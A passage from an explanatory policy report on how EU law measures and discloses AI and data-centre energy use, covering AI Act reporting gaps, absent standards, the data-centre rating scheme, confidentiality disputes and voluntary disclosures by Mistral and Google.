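| Whole server, including idle hours | 160 kWh + 3 kW × 8 hours | 184 kWh | 0.46 Wh |
| The same with an efficient data centre's overhead | 184 kWh × PUE of 1.1 | 202 kWh | 0.51 Wh |
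| The same with an average data centre's overhead | 184 kWh × PUE of 1.58 | 291 kWh | 0.73 Wh |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, although the server did the same work in every row. Google counted all of these layers when it published an energy figure for its Gemini assistant in 2025, but no EU rule required it to count more than the chips.

Idle time adds little here because the server is busy for most of the day. If demand fell and the server worked for only four hours, it would produce 100,000 answers and use 100 kilowatt-hours, 60 of them while idle. The energy per answer would rise from 0.46 to 1 watt-hour, but a provider that counted only working chips would still report 0.22 watt-hours. That method is therefore most misleading for models that few people use and for companies that keep a lot of spare capacity for busy periods.

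Alder and colleagues prefer to report the server's energy use and the PUE separately, mainly because the server's energy use closely follows what the developer controls, such as model size, the amount of data and software efficiency. If the provider in the example moved its server from the average building to the efficient one, a combined figure would fall by 30% without any change to the model. Separate figures would show that the saving came from the building, and readers could multiply them to get the total.

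Power distribution units, which feed electricity to the servers, can accurately measure consumption at this level. But not all data centres track it this way, and installing the meters takes time. Large cloud companies may already have them, so the method could put smaller firms at a disadvantage. Under the proposal by Alder and colleagues, companies without readings could still estimate consumption from peak power. In the example, the estimate is 240 kilowatt-hours over 24 hours, 30% more than a meter on the server would show. Because such estimates are usually too high, providers would have a reason to measure, which seems a sensible way to design the rule.

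The proposal defines the server level as all "utilized" servers, but it's unclear whether that includes a machine that stands ready all day without receiving a request. An official method would have to specify whether such machines count and how to divide a server's energy when several models share it.

### The standards that the Commission has not requested

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, Cenelec, are responsible for the AI Act's standards. These private organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

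The Act requires the Commission to include energy in its request for standards. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the request "shall also ask for" documents on high-risk systems' resource use and on energy-efficient general-purpose models.

The European Commission's current request for standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. It includes environmental protection among the Act's general aims, to which all the standards should contribute, but its detailed instructions do not mention electricity, water or materials.

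On the available evidence, the European Commission never requested standards for measuring AI's energy use. The usual explanation for their absence is that the standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, are late, as they are with much of their other work. The Bundesnetzagentur writes that one request does address energy and that the bodies have yet to deliver. However, when the Commission described the work to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, it mentioned only two requests to CEN and Cenelec, the original from May 2023 and its replacement from June 2025. No separate request on energy seems to be public.

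The omission probably arose because the 2025 decision keeps the scope of the 2023 request, which the Commission issued about three weeks before Parliament voted for its environmental amendments. At that time, the Commission's proposal for the Act contained nothing about energy standards. But the decision also says that the request should reflect the final text of the Act, and the Commission rewrote the detailed requirements for that purpose, so it had both the opportunity and the duty to add energy. Its best defence is that "without undue delay" sets no date, though that defence gets weaker every year.

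The request expires on 28 February 2027. If CEN and Cenelec have not finished by then, the Commission will have to extend or replace it, and could add energy at the same time.

### Measuring or only documenting

Even if the Commission ordered the missing documents, they might not specify which equipment's energy use to measure. Article 40(2) refers to "reporting and documentation processes". A standard for such processes could require a company to name a person responsible for energy, record consumption at set stages and review the results once a year. Two companies could both comply while one measured the energy used by its chips and the other measured the energy used by whole servers.

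A stricter standard would also fit the wording, because the processes are meant to improve performance, and a company can hardly show an improvement without comparable figures. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards also supports a stricter approach. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. But the checklist applies only to standards that the Commission plans to cite in the Official Journal, and Article 40(2) lets the Commission ask for less formal documents on energy.

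A standard on measuring energy use would have different legal effects for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Act doesn't require high-risk systems to be efficient, so there is no requirement that following the standard could be presumed to satisfy. Providers of general-purpose models, however, must report a figure for energy use. If the Commission requested and cited a standard for calculating it, a provider that followed the standard could presume its figure was acceptable, while one that used another method would have to justify it.

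Of the ten areas in which the Commission has already requested standards, quality management is the most closely related to energy use. The Commission did not request a standard on technical documentation, but told CEN and Cenelec to cover those requirements in other standards, particularly the one on quality management. That standard could specify how the maker of a hiring tool should state its computing resources, for example in hours per type of chip. Outsiders could then estimate the energy used, even if the standard did not mention energy.

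### Late standards and closed meetings

CEN and Cenelec were supposed to deliver standards in all ten areas by 31 August 2025. In February 2026, almost 33 months after its first request, the Commission had not cited any of the standards it had requested for the AI Act. It had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems with their level of detail, structure and the way they fitted together. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It was not planning to write "common specifications", the substitute rules that Article 41 of the Act lets it adopt when standards fail.

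Adopting international standards can save time, but not all of them suit the Act. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because "risk" means something different in the standard than in the Act. An international method for measuring electricity should be easier to adopt, since a kilowatt-hour is the same unit everywhere.

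Industry has a strong presence in JTC 21, but the extent is disputed. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a later survey within the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right if some consultants called themselves independent. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

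The committee also lacks strong environmental representation. EU law gives organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment a formal place in standard-setting. The Commission describes the consumer organisation as very active in JTC 21 and the trade unions as active in several groups. The Environmental Coalition on Standards seems to follow the work but take little part in technical discussions. That is understandable, since none of the ten areas concerns the environment, but it also means that few participants are likely to notice this omission.

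Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 that the process was neither open nor balanced. She opened an inquiry that September, separate from the one about the Code of Practice. In April 2026 she wrote to the Commission that important issues remained, in a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The public could not see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership.

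The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that the standards go through a meaningful review before it approves them. She also noted its work to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so. The decision clears the Commission's supervision of the process but does not address whether it should have asked for energy standards, which was not part of the complaint.

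The dispute over access could affect who can read a future energy method. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires the Commission to disclose harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. An energy method in a less formal document would never be cited there, so by the Commission's reasoning the ruling would not give anyone a right to see it. Researchers might have to buy the document from a national standards body to find out what a company's energy figure includes.

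### The power to prescribe a method

The Commission can define the energy figure for general-purpose models without CEN or Cenelec. Article 53(5) lets it set measurement and calculation methods by delegated act for the entries on computing resources and energy. Such an act would bind every provider that has to keep the technical documentation, whether or not it signed the Code of Practice. Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object. The power runs until August 2029 and renews automatically unless either of them opposes the renewal.

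A delegated act could prescribe the server boundary, default values for missing data and the treatment of idle machines. That would make enforcement much easier, because the AI Office could check a provider's calculation against a rule instead of arguing about what a careful engineer would have done. Alder and colleagues want the Commission to go further and name inference expressly in the annexes. The Commission would probably have to use its separate power to amend the annexes for that, and neither power would make the figures public.

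LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from early 2026, seen by the news service MLex, that put energy reporting among the "de-prioritised" items. It was unclear whether this ruled out adoption that year. The top priority was the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission finished in time for August. This procedure for fining providers, including for incorrect energy figures, was therefore in place before the Commission had settled how to calculate those figures.

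Two months after the note, the Commission asked the industry how to measure AI's energy use, as part of a study it had commissioned on energy-efficient and low-emission AI. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported on 10 April that the consultation would stay open until 15 May. The Commission can give the legal act low priority and still pursue the study, since it needs a workable method before it can make one compulsory. A hasty rule could also have limited measurement to the chips, the easiest boundary, for years. However, providers have had to record energy use since August 2025, and the AI Office cannot easily compare files completed without a common method.

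The consultation addressed developers and deployers of all sizes and their suppliers of components and services, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. It made sense to include suppliers because cloud companies often hold meter readings that developers lack. Researchers and environmental groups were not part of the main audience, and the Commission's stated aim was an "industry-informed" framework. The companies that know the most about the data also have an interest in a method that makes their figures look small.

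Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, sets out the data that the Commission considers necessary:

- computing resources, such as the number of operations, the power draw and the load on the hardware
- electricity use, measured through software or with physical meters
- hardware, including the type and configuration, where it runs and the data centre's overhead
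- supporting information, such as the measurement method, the assumptions and the energy supply

This list would provide data for every row of the server calculation above. Load data would show the idle hours, and the location and energy supply would make it possible to convert energy use into carbon emissions. The list covers far more than the Code's form, so the consultation included a question about how easily companies could obtain the data for both training and inference.

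The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the combined answers without quoting respondents. The study is not known to have produced an official method so far. The European Ombudsman closed the energy inquiry in October with an appeal that suggests the work was still unfinished then.

### A possible energy label

The study is also meant to help design a label for AI's energy use and emissions. Unlike the energy entry, a label would reach buyers. The Commission has meanwhile proposed a colour-coded label for data centres, but it would not rate the models running in them.

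A label for models needs a unit that allows a fair comparison, and the consultation asked companies which performance indicators to use. If one model uses 0.5 watt-hours per answer and gets half its answers right, while another uses 0.8 and gets 90% right, the first uses less energy per answer but more per correct answer (1 watt-hour, compared with 0.89). Answers also vary in length, and a model that reasons extensively before replying may use many times more electricity on a hard question than on an easy one. A label would probably have to rely on a fixed set of test tasks, and companies could then tune their models to do well on those tasks.

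Article 53(5) also does not let the Commission order a company to display a label. It covers methods for documentation that stays confidential. Without new legislation, a label would have to be voluntary, and providers with poor results could leave it off.

### Codes of conduct

A single company or an association can write a voluntary code under Article 95, and the code may apply to any AI system, even a chatbot on a careers page. The Bundesnetzagentur stresses that a code should have clear objectives and indicators to measure whether companies meet them.

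For practical help, the regulator points to German and European projects that are not codes under Article 95. The Green AI Guidelines, from the German AI Association and a German environment ministry programme for smaller businesses, cover procurement, software and the choice of hardware and data centres. SustAIn, a research consortium that includes the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, has written checklists for the social, environmental and economic sustainability of AI systems. SustainML, whose partners include IBM and several research institutes, builds tools that show developers the carbon footprint of their design choices.

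A company could use this material to write a respectable code, but it could also write one that counts only the energy used by active chips and promises to cut that figure by 10%. The Act neither prescribes a method nor penalises a company for missing its own target. Codes would be more useful once an official method exists, because outsiders could then judge the promises against a common measure.

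### The review in August 2028

The Commission must publish a report on energy-efficiency standards for general-purpose models by August 2028 and every four years after that. In it, the Commission may call for binding measures. Article 112 also requires the Commission to evaluate, by the same date and every three years after that, how well voluntary codes of conduct work, including on environmental sustainability.

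The Commission will have to report on the progress of standards for general-purpose models, but it has not yet requested any. A request made now would leave about 20 months before the report. The standards for high-risk systems have already taken considerably longer, and none has reached the Official Journal. A lack of progress could become an argument for binding rules, though the Commission would be largely responsible for the delay.

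A recommendation for binding measures would also only start the legislative process. The AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, and the much narrower Omnibus took eight. If the Commission proposed a new law on the day of its report, it would enter into force between April 2029 and December 2031 on similar timing, and companies would probably then have a transition period. The Commission can adopt a measurement method under Article 53(5) at any time before then.

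## What data centres and large companies must report under other EU laws

Data-centre operators already have a legal method for measuring energy use, which AI developers lack. The method comes from the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and applies to individual sites. Separate rules on sustainability reporting apply to whole companies. Neither set of rules deals with AI models as such.

### What a data centre reports

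The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) requires member states to make larger data centres publish information about their energy performance, except for sites that work only for defence and civil protection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and covers sites whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is about 50 servers with eight high-end AI chips each, at 10 kilowatts per server. Almost any site that trains a large model meets this threshold, but a company that runs a small model on a few servers does not.

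Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They send a European database their total energy consumption, the energy their computing equipment used, their water intake, the waste heat that others reused, and the renewable energy they used or bought. They also report details such as floor area, refrigerants and data traffic. The regulation requires them to measure total energy where power enters the site, and computing energy at the battery systems that protect the servers from power cuts. An operator therefore can't report only the energy its chips use, as the provider of an AI model can.

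The Commission calculates four ratios from these figures. For a fictional site that uses 80 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, 64 of them for computing, they might look like this:

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | 80 GWh total ÷ 64 GWh for computing | 1.25 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | 40,000 m³ of water ÷ 64,000 MWh for computing | 0.63 m³ per MWh |
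| Energy reuse factor | 8 GWh of reused heat ÷ 80 GWh total | 0.10 |
| Renewable energy factor | 60 GWh renewable ÷ 80 GWh total | 0.75 |

The water figure leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity. Operators don't have to report embodied impact or how much of their computing is AI. The computing capacity indicator is little help because it relies on SERT, a benchmark designed for ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

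### How complete the totals are

*Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's figures for 2025 put data centres' electricity use at 20.7 terawatt-hours (TWh), about as much as Croatia uses, and their water use at more than 8 million cubic metres. These totals are incomplete. The European Commission's *In focus* (2025) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that all EU data centres used 70 TWh in 2024 and will use 115 TWh by 2030. Steady growth between those two figures would put 2025 use at about 76 TWh, so the Commission's figure covers only about 27% of the likely total.

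Some of the gap is legitimate because small sites don't have to report, but many operators that should report don't. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* puts compliance at 36% of eligible sites. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) cites an unnamed Commission official who said half of about 770 sites had reported this year. The two figures may refer to different years or to different counts of eligible sites. If the missing sites are the same size on average as those that reported, all eligible sites together would use about 41 TWh based on the official's figure and 58 TWh based on the Irish Examiner's.

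Weak compliance also makes trends hard to interpret. Stanciuc reports that electricity use rose by 26% and water use by 52% in 2024. If the share of sites that report rose from 36% to 50%, the recorded total would grow by 39% even if no site used more power. In the first round, operators could also leave out even their total energy and water use if they gave a technical reason. The Journal, an Irish news site, found that Ireland had missed the first two rounds of reporting. This is a large omission because data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity.

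### The A-to-G label

The second phase of the scheme is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, published on 21 September 2026. It introduces a label that grades individual data centres from A to G, like the labels on fridges.

Accounts differ on what the grades cover. Mereu describes a rating based on energy, water, waste heat, clean energy and flexibility towards the power grid. The draft of March 2026 had two grades, one for PUE and one for water. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Linklaters, describes the other indicators as shown on the label but not graded. The final label probably keeps this structure, since a single grade would need a formula for weighing reused heat against water, and none of these accounts mentions one.

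The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) required a PUE of at most 1.15 for an A, 1.25 for a B and 1.35 for a C. The fictional site above would get a B, and a site at the 2023 global average of 1.58 would get a D at best.

Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the regulation, and the first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The two institutions can reject a delegated regulation but not amend it. This period ran until about 21 November 2026, unless one of them asked for more time. If neither objected, the regulation can take effect without a vote. The Commission plans a first review by the end of 2028.

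The grades measure efficiency, not consumption. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment at full load and a PUE of 1.1 uses 964 GWh a year and gets an A under the draft. A site with one megawatt and a PUE of 1.5 uses 13 GWh and gets a D or worse. The label would therefore mislead someone who wants to know which site puts more strain on the local grid.

A data centre's PUE can even get worse when it installs more efficient chips. Suppose a site uses 10 GWh for computing and 3 GWh for cooling and other overheads, which gives it a PUE of 1.3 and a grade of C. It then installs chips that do the same work with 8 GWh. If the overheads fall only slightly, to 2.9 GWh, total consumption drops by 16%, but the PUE rises to 1.36 and the grade falls to D.

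The renewable energy factor can overstate how much renewable power a data centre uses, because operators can count guarantees of origin, which are certificates proving that somebody fed a certain amount of renewable electricity into the grid. A site that runs on gas power at night can buy certificates for solar power generated at noon and report a factor of 100%. Mereu, following the news site EUobserver, calls this a loophole because the rules match certificates to consumption over a year rather than by the hour. A draft from July 2026 could also allow operators to count nuclear power, according to Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres*. Nuclear power is low-carbon but not renewable, so the factor would no longer measure only renewable energy.

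Industry groups, including the technology trade association CCIA, object that uniform criteria ignore differences in climate and water stress (Peters, 2026, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). They have a point, because the same building would get a worse grade in Seville than in northern Sweden, where it needs less cooling. Operators already report how hot their location is, so the Commission has the data to adjust for climate, but an adjusted grade would hide the extra electricity used in Seville. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a news item from an EU agency, describes the aim as comparing sites in the same region, where the objection matters less.

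### Minimum performance standards

A bad grade has no direct consequences for an operator. Minimum standards would, and the Commission is consulting on them until 14 December 2026. Mereu lists these thresholds:

- a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030
- a PUE below 1.3 for new ones by design, and below 1.4 within three years of operation
- at most 0.4 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour of computing by 2030
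- 100% renewable energy by 2030

The water limit would be demanding. The reported totals for 2025 work out to 0.39 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour of all energy used. Computing uses only part of that energy, so the figure per megawatt-hour of computing is higher, and the average reporting site would be above the limit. The PUE limit for existing sites is much less demanding. Bringing a site from 1.58 to 1.5 saves 5% of its electricity. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. If capacity tripled at the same load and every site improved its PUE from 1.5 to 1.3, electricity use would still grow by 160%.

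According to ManagEnergy, the Commission plans to propose the standards in the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the Council would then have to negotiate the proposal, so Mereu is too early in expecting the standards to become binding that quarter. The study meant to support the proposal runs for 24 months from early 2026, so it may finish well after the proposal is made.

### Who may see a single site's figures

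The 2024 regulation allows the public to see totals and averages for each member state and the EU as a whole. National averages for a type or size of site appear only if at least three sites contributed data. The Commission can see every site's figures, and member states can see those for sites on their territory, but Article 5(5) requires them to keep the figures confidential. Researchers and neighbours therefore can't get them from regulators, as is also the case with the energy entry under the AI Act.

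This fits awkwardly with the directive, which requires operators to make the information public unless laws on trade secrets and confidentiality protect it. The regulation's recitals also state that an operator "should make public" its figures. One way to reconcile these rules is for operators to publish their own data while authorities keep their copies secret, but the secrecy would then achieve little. In practice, much depends on national rules, and EUDCA, the European data-centre association, warns operators that knowing the EU framework isn't enough to comply.

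Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* traced the confidentiality clause to industry lobbying. The investigation named Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The Commission denied copying their text. Its consultation had included three workshops and more than a hundred written contributions, according to Landmark Chambers' *The EU data centre regulation*, a barristers' blog. Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Members of the European Parliament then called it "unlawful" and asked the Commission to drop it, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

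### The complaint under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention is a treaty that gives the public the rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. The EU joined in 2005. At the end of September 2026, Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, complained to the convention's compliance committee that the Commission was violating all three rights.

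For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), Lighthouse Reports first filed information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, and asked the Commission for a sample of the database. It describes the response as a "wall of silence". The newsroom's *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the new label doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces real figures on electricity, water and heat with efficiency ratios.

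The criticism of ratios is fair, as the two sites with 964 and 13 GWh show. But Lighthouse overstates what the database contains. It describes the indicators as a source on CO2 emissions, which operators don't report. An outsider with the site figures could estimate emissions from energy use, the local grid and the fuel for back-up generators. Nobody could identify the "AI data centres" Lighthouse mentions, because the database sorts sites by how they serve customers, not by what they compute.

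Much of the legal dispute is about what counts as an emission. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains that, under EU law, the public interest in disclosing information on emissions into the environment overrides commercial interests. Exhaust from a site's diesel generators would clearly qualify, while water intake isn't an emission. Electricity use is harder to classify because the emissions come from a power station elsewhere. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice read "emissions" broadly in two cases on pesticides and biocides, but it didn't extend the term to everything with a link to emissions.

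Lighthouse has a better argument for these other figures. The convention lets authorities protect commercial secrets, but they must read that exception narrowly and consider the public interest. Article 5(5) treats every figure from every site as commercially sensitive in advance, from total water use to the type of refrigerant, so an authority that follows it cannot weigh the public interest case by case. A rule that let operators claim secrecy for particular figures, with reasons, would be much easier to defend.

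One argument for confidentiality is that publication would help competitors. A rival that knew a site's monthly or yearly electricity use could estimate how full the site was and how fast the operator was growing. If the site had one large customer, the figure would also reveal information about that customer's business. According to people close to the matter cited by the Irish Examiner, the Commission's internal position is that publication might lead operators to stop reporting. That would seriously weaken a database that is already missing many sites. But reporting is a legal duty, and most operators may have ignored it even though their data was guaranteed to stay secret. Better enforcement by member states would address the problem more directly.

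Anonymous data could be a compromise. Papaevangelou asked the Commission for 2023 and 2024 figures on individual sites, with the sites' names removed. That might protect operators well enough in countries with many data centres, such as Germany or the Netherlands, but where there are only two large ones, anyone could guess which figures belonged to which site.

The committee was due to decide in November 2026 whether the complaint is admissible, but no ruling had been reported by early December. Admitting the complaint would only allow the committee to examine it. The committee could then find that the EU is breaking the convention, but it can't strike down Article 5(5) or order the Commission to release a file. Transparency International EU counts five earlier findings of non-compliance against the EU, on access to justice and public participation, with two of those cases still open.

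### Corporate sustainability reports

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires large companies to publish information about their environmental and social impact in their annual reports, and an auditor must check it. These figures are public under the company's name, unlike a model's energy entry or a data centre's report to the database.

Companies report on "material" topics, meaning those where they have a significant impact or face a significant financial risk. An AI company would struggle to argue that energy is not material. Under the reporting standards for climate, companies report their energy consumption and their greenhouse gas emissions in three "scopes": emissions from the company's own fuel, from the energy it buys, and from its suppliers and customers. Separate standards cover water and the use of materials.

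How much this reporting reveals about AI depends on who owns the computers. Suppose a developer uses 1 GWh in its offices and 100 GWh in data centres that belong to a cloud company. The energy figure covers the developer's own operations, so it could be as low as 1 GWh. The other 100 GWh would appear only as supply-chain emissions, in tonnes of CO2. Companies may estimate these emissions from their spending. At 0.1 kilograms of CO2 per euro, a cloud bill of €200 million gives an estimate of 20,000 tonnes. If the cloud company then cut its prices by 20%, the estimate would fall to 16,000 tonnes even if electricity use stayed the same.

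The energy figure for a cloud company that trains its own models includes its data centres, but it also includes email, video, file storage and whatever its customers run. The standards don't require the company to report the energy used for AI separately.

The EU then narrowed the group of companies that have to report. In April 2025 it postponed the first reports of most companies by two years. In February 2026, after a deal the previous December, it raised the thresholds:

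| | Directive of 2022 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Two of three: over 250 employees, over €50 million turnover, over €25 million in assets; also listed smaller firms | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover |
| Groups with a parent outside the EU | Over €150 million turnover in the EU, and a large or listed subsidiary or a branch with over €40 million | Over €450 million turnover in the EU, and a subsidiary or branch with over €200 million |
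| Start for most companies | Financial year 2025 | Financial year 2027; 2028 for groups from outside the EU |

The Commission's original proposal, which had a lower turnover threshold, would already have exempted about 80% of the companies covered. The employee threshold matters most for AI because training a model takes far more chips than people. A European developer with 900 staff could use more electricity than a car manufacturer's offices and not have to report. The big American cloud companies remain covered because of their sales in Europe, but their first reports under these rules aren't due until 2029.

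The amendment also protects smaller suppliers. A company that has to report can't require a supplier with up to 1,000 employees to provide more information than a voluntary standard for small firms covers. That standard covers the supplier's company-wide energy use, so an employer wouldn't learn from it how much electricity its hiring tool uses per CV.

White & Case's overview, *Data centres and energy consumption*, lists several other EU laws that affect data centres. For example, ecodesign rules limit how much power idle servers may draw, and the EU's "taxonomy" defines which investments in data centres count as green. These rules concern equipment and investments, so they don't produce figures for AI models either.

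### Why the figures don't add up to a model's footprint

Suppose a company trained a language model in the United States and now sells access to it. The company runs the model in rented space in Germany, in a cloud company's data centre in Sweden and at several American sites.

| Use of the model | Electricity used by the whole site | Electricity used by the model | In the European database? |
|---|---|---|---|
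| Rented space in Germany | 150 GWh | 12 GWh | Yes, within the site's total |
| Cloud data centre in Sweden | 400 GWh | 30 GWh | Yes, within the site's total |
| American sites, answering users | Not reported in the EU | 58 GWh | No |
| Training in the United States | Not reported in the EU | 20 GWh | No |

The model used 120 GWh, of which 42 GWh are included in the totals in the European database. An official with full access would see 550 GWh for the two European sites and could conclude only that the model used between zero and 550 GWh there. The German site might also serve a bank and a streaming service. Its operator may know how much each customer uses but doesn't have to report it. The regulation even allows operators of shared sites to collect customers' figures anonymously.

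Real models are spread at least as widely. Anthropic's Claude models are available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, each of which has data centres in many countries. Training often takes place entirely outside the EU. xAI, for instance, trained Grok 3 in Memphis, Tennessee, so European data-centre totals don't include the electricity used to train it, although Europeans use the model.

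Dividing up the sites' figures would also require rules that don't exist yet. If the Swedish site keeps a tenth of its servers idle as a reserve, someone has to decide whether the model's share of that reserve should depend on its average use, its peak use or what its developer pays. *Why carbon attribution is the next data centre sustainability challenge*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, treats both how to allocate AI's emissions and who must report them as unsettled.

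The developer is best placed to add up the four rows, using meter readings from its cloud suppliers. But if it follows the Code of Practice, it records only the 20 GWh used for training, not the 100 GWh used to answer users.

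## What Mistral and Google disclosed without being required to

A few AI developers have published the figures that these laws fail to produce, although the AI Act did not require them to. In July 2025 the French company Mistral AI published a life-cycle analysis of its language model Mistral Large 2. A month later Google published figures for the electricity use, carbon emissions and water use of a typical question to its Gemini assistant, and in December 2026 OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT.

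### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

A life-cycle analysis adds up a product's impacts from the making of its parts to its use. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out this one with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives these results:

| | Training, plus use up to January 2025 | One response of 400 tokens (about 300 words) |
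|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres |
| Materials | 660 kg of antimony equivalent | 0.16 milligrams |

Antimony equivalent is a unit that weights metals and minerals by their scarcity. Mining 1 kg of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony equivalent, so the model's total is the same as mining about 280 kg of gold.

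Mistral's analysis has a wide boundary, covering the manufacture of servers as well as the electricity for chips, ordinary processors and cooling. It bases emissions on the local power grid, regardless of any clean energy a company may have bought. Its count for a response excludes users' phones and computers. The hardware figures are the weakest part. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) attributes this to a lack of data from chip makers such as Nvidia. Mistral calls the whole study a first approximation.

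Mistral's largest omission is electricity use, which readers can't calculate from the carbon figure without knowing the grid's carbon intensity. On the two example grids in the first section, a response that emits 1.14 grams of CO2 would use 23 watt-hours at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 2.3 watt-hours at 500. The actual use would be lower, because the 1.14 grams includes emissions from hardware. Carbone 4 found that electricity was the main source of emissions, so it must have had a consumption figure. Mistral could copy that figure into its technical file with almost no effort.

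Mistral also combined training and use in one total. In February 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, still considered the report the best data available but complained that it did not separate the two. Mistral later put training at 95% of the model's life-cycle emissions, according to Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025), a blog post by two researchers. That would leave about 1,000 tonnes for use, or some 900 million responses at 1.14 grams each. The period covered is also unclear, because Mistral refers to 18 months of use by January 2025 but released the model only in July 2024.

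### Google's median prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google measured the electricity used by its Gemini app. Google identified every model behind the app, including the small ones that rank answers and route prompts. It measured the electricity used by those models' servers, added the electricity used by idle machines and data centre overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts.

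Google estimated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, processors and memory 0.06, and idle machines and overhead 0.02 each. A narrower method, which counted only active chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, gave 0.10 watt-hours.

Google calculated its median by ranking models by their average energy per prompt, not by ranking individual prompts, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a small model that used 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and 40% went to a large one that used 2, the median would be 0.24 watt-hours, but the average would be 0.94. Only the average can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get total consumption. The median would stay the same even if the large model used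 10 watt-hours per prompt.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort an average. That makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but not for finding out how much electricity Gemini uses in total.

The carbon figure also depends on Google's use of "market-based" emissions, which credit a company for the clean energy it buys. Its electricity emitted 94 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024 by that measure, but 345 grams when calculated from the grids where its data centres are. Using the grid-based number and the same allowance for hardware, the median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure.

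The study covers only text and leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water* reports that Google is still working on including images, video and "deep research", the long searches in which a model reads many sources before it answers. These are likely to use far more energy than a short text answer.

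Google also reported that the median prompt's energy use had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. But the company's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). According to the Hugging Face post, 400 million people sending one median prompt a day would use 35 gigawatt-hours a year, about 0.1% of the electricity Google used in 2024. Typical text prompts on that scale don't explain the company's growing demand, but Google hasn't published the number of prompts.

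### OpenAI's study of 2026

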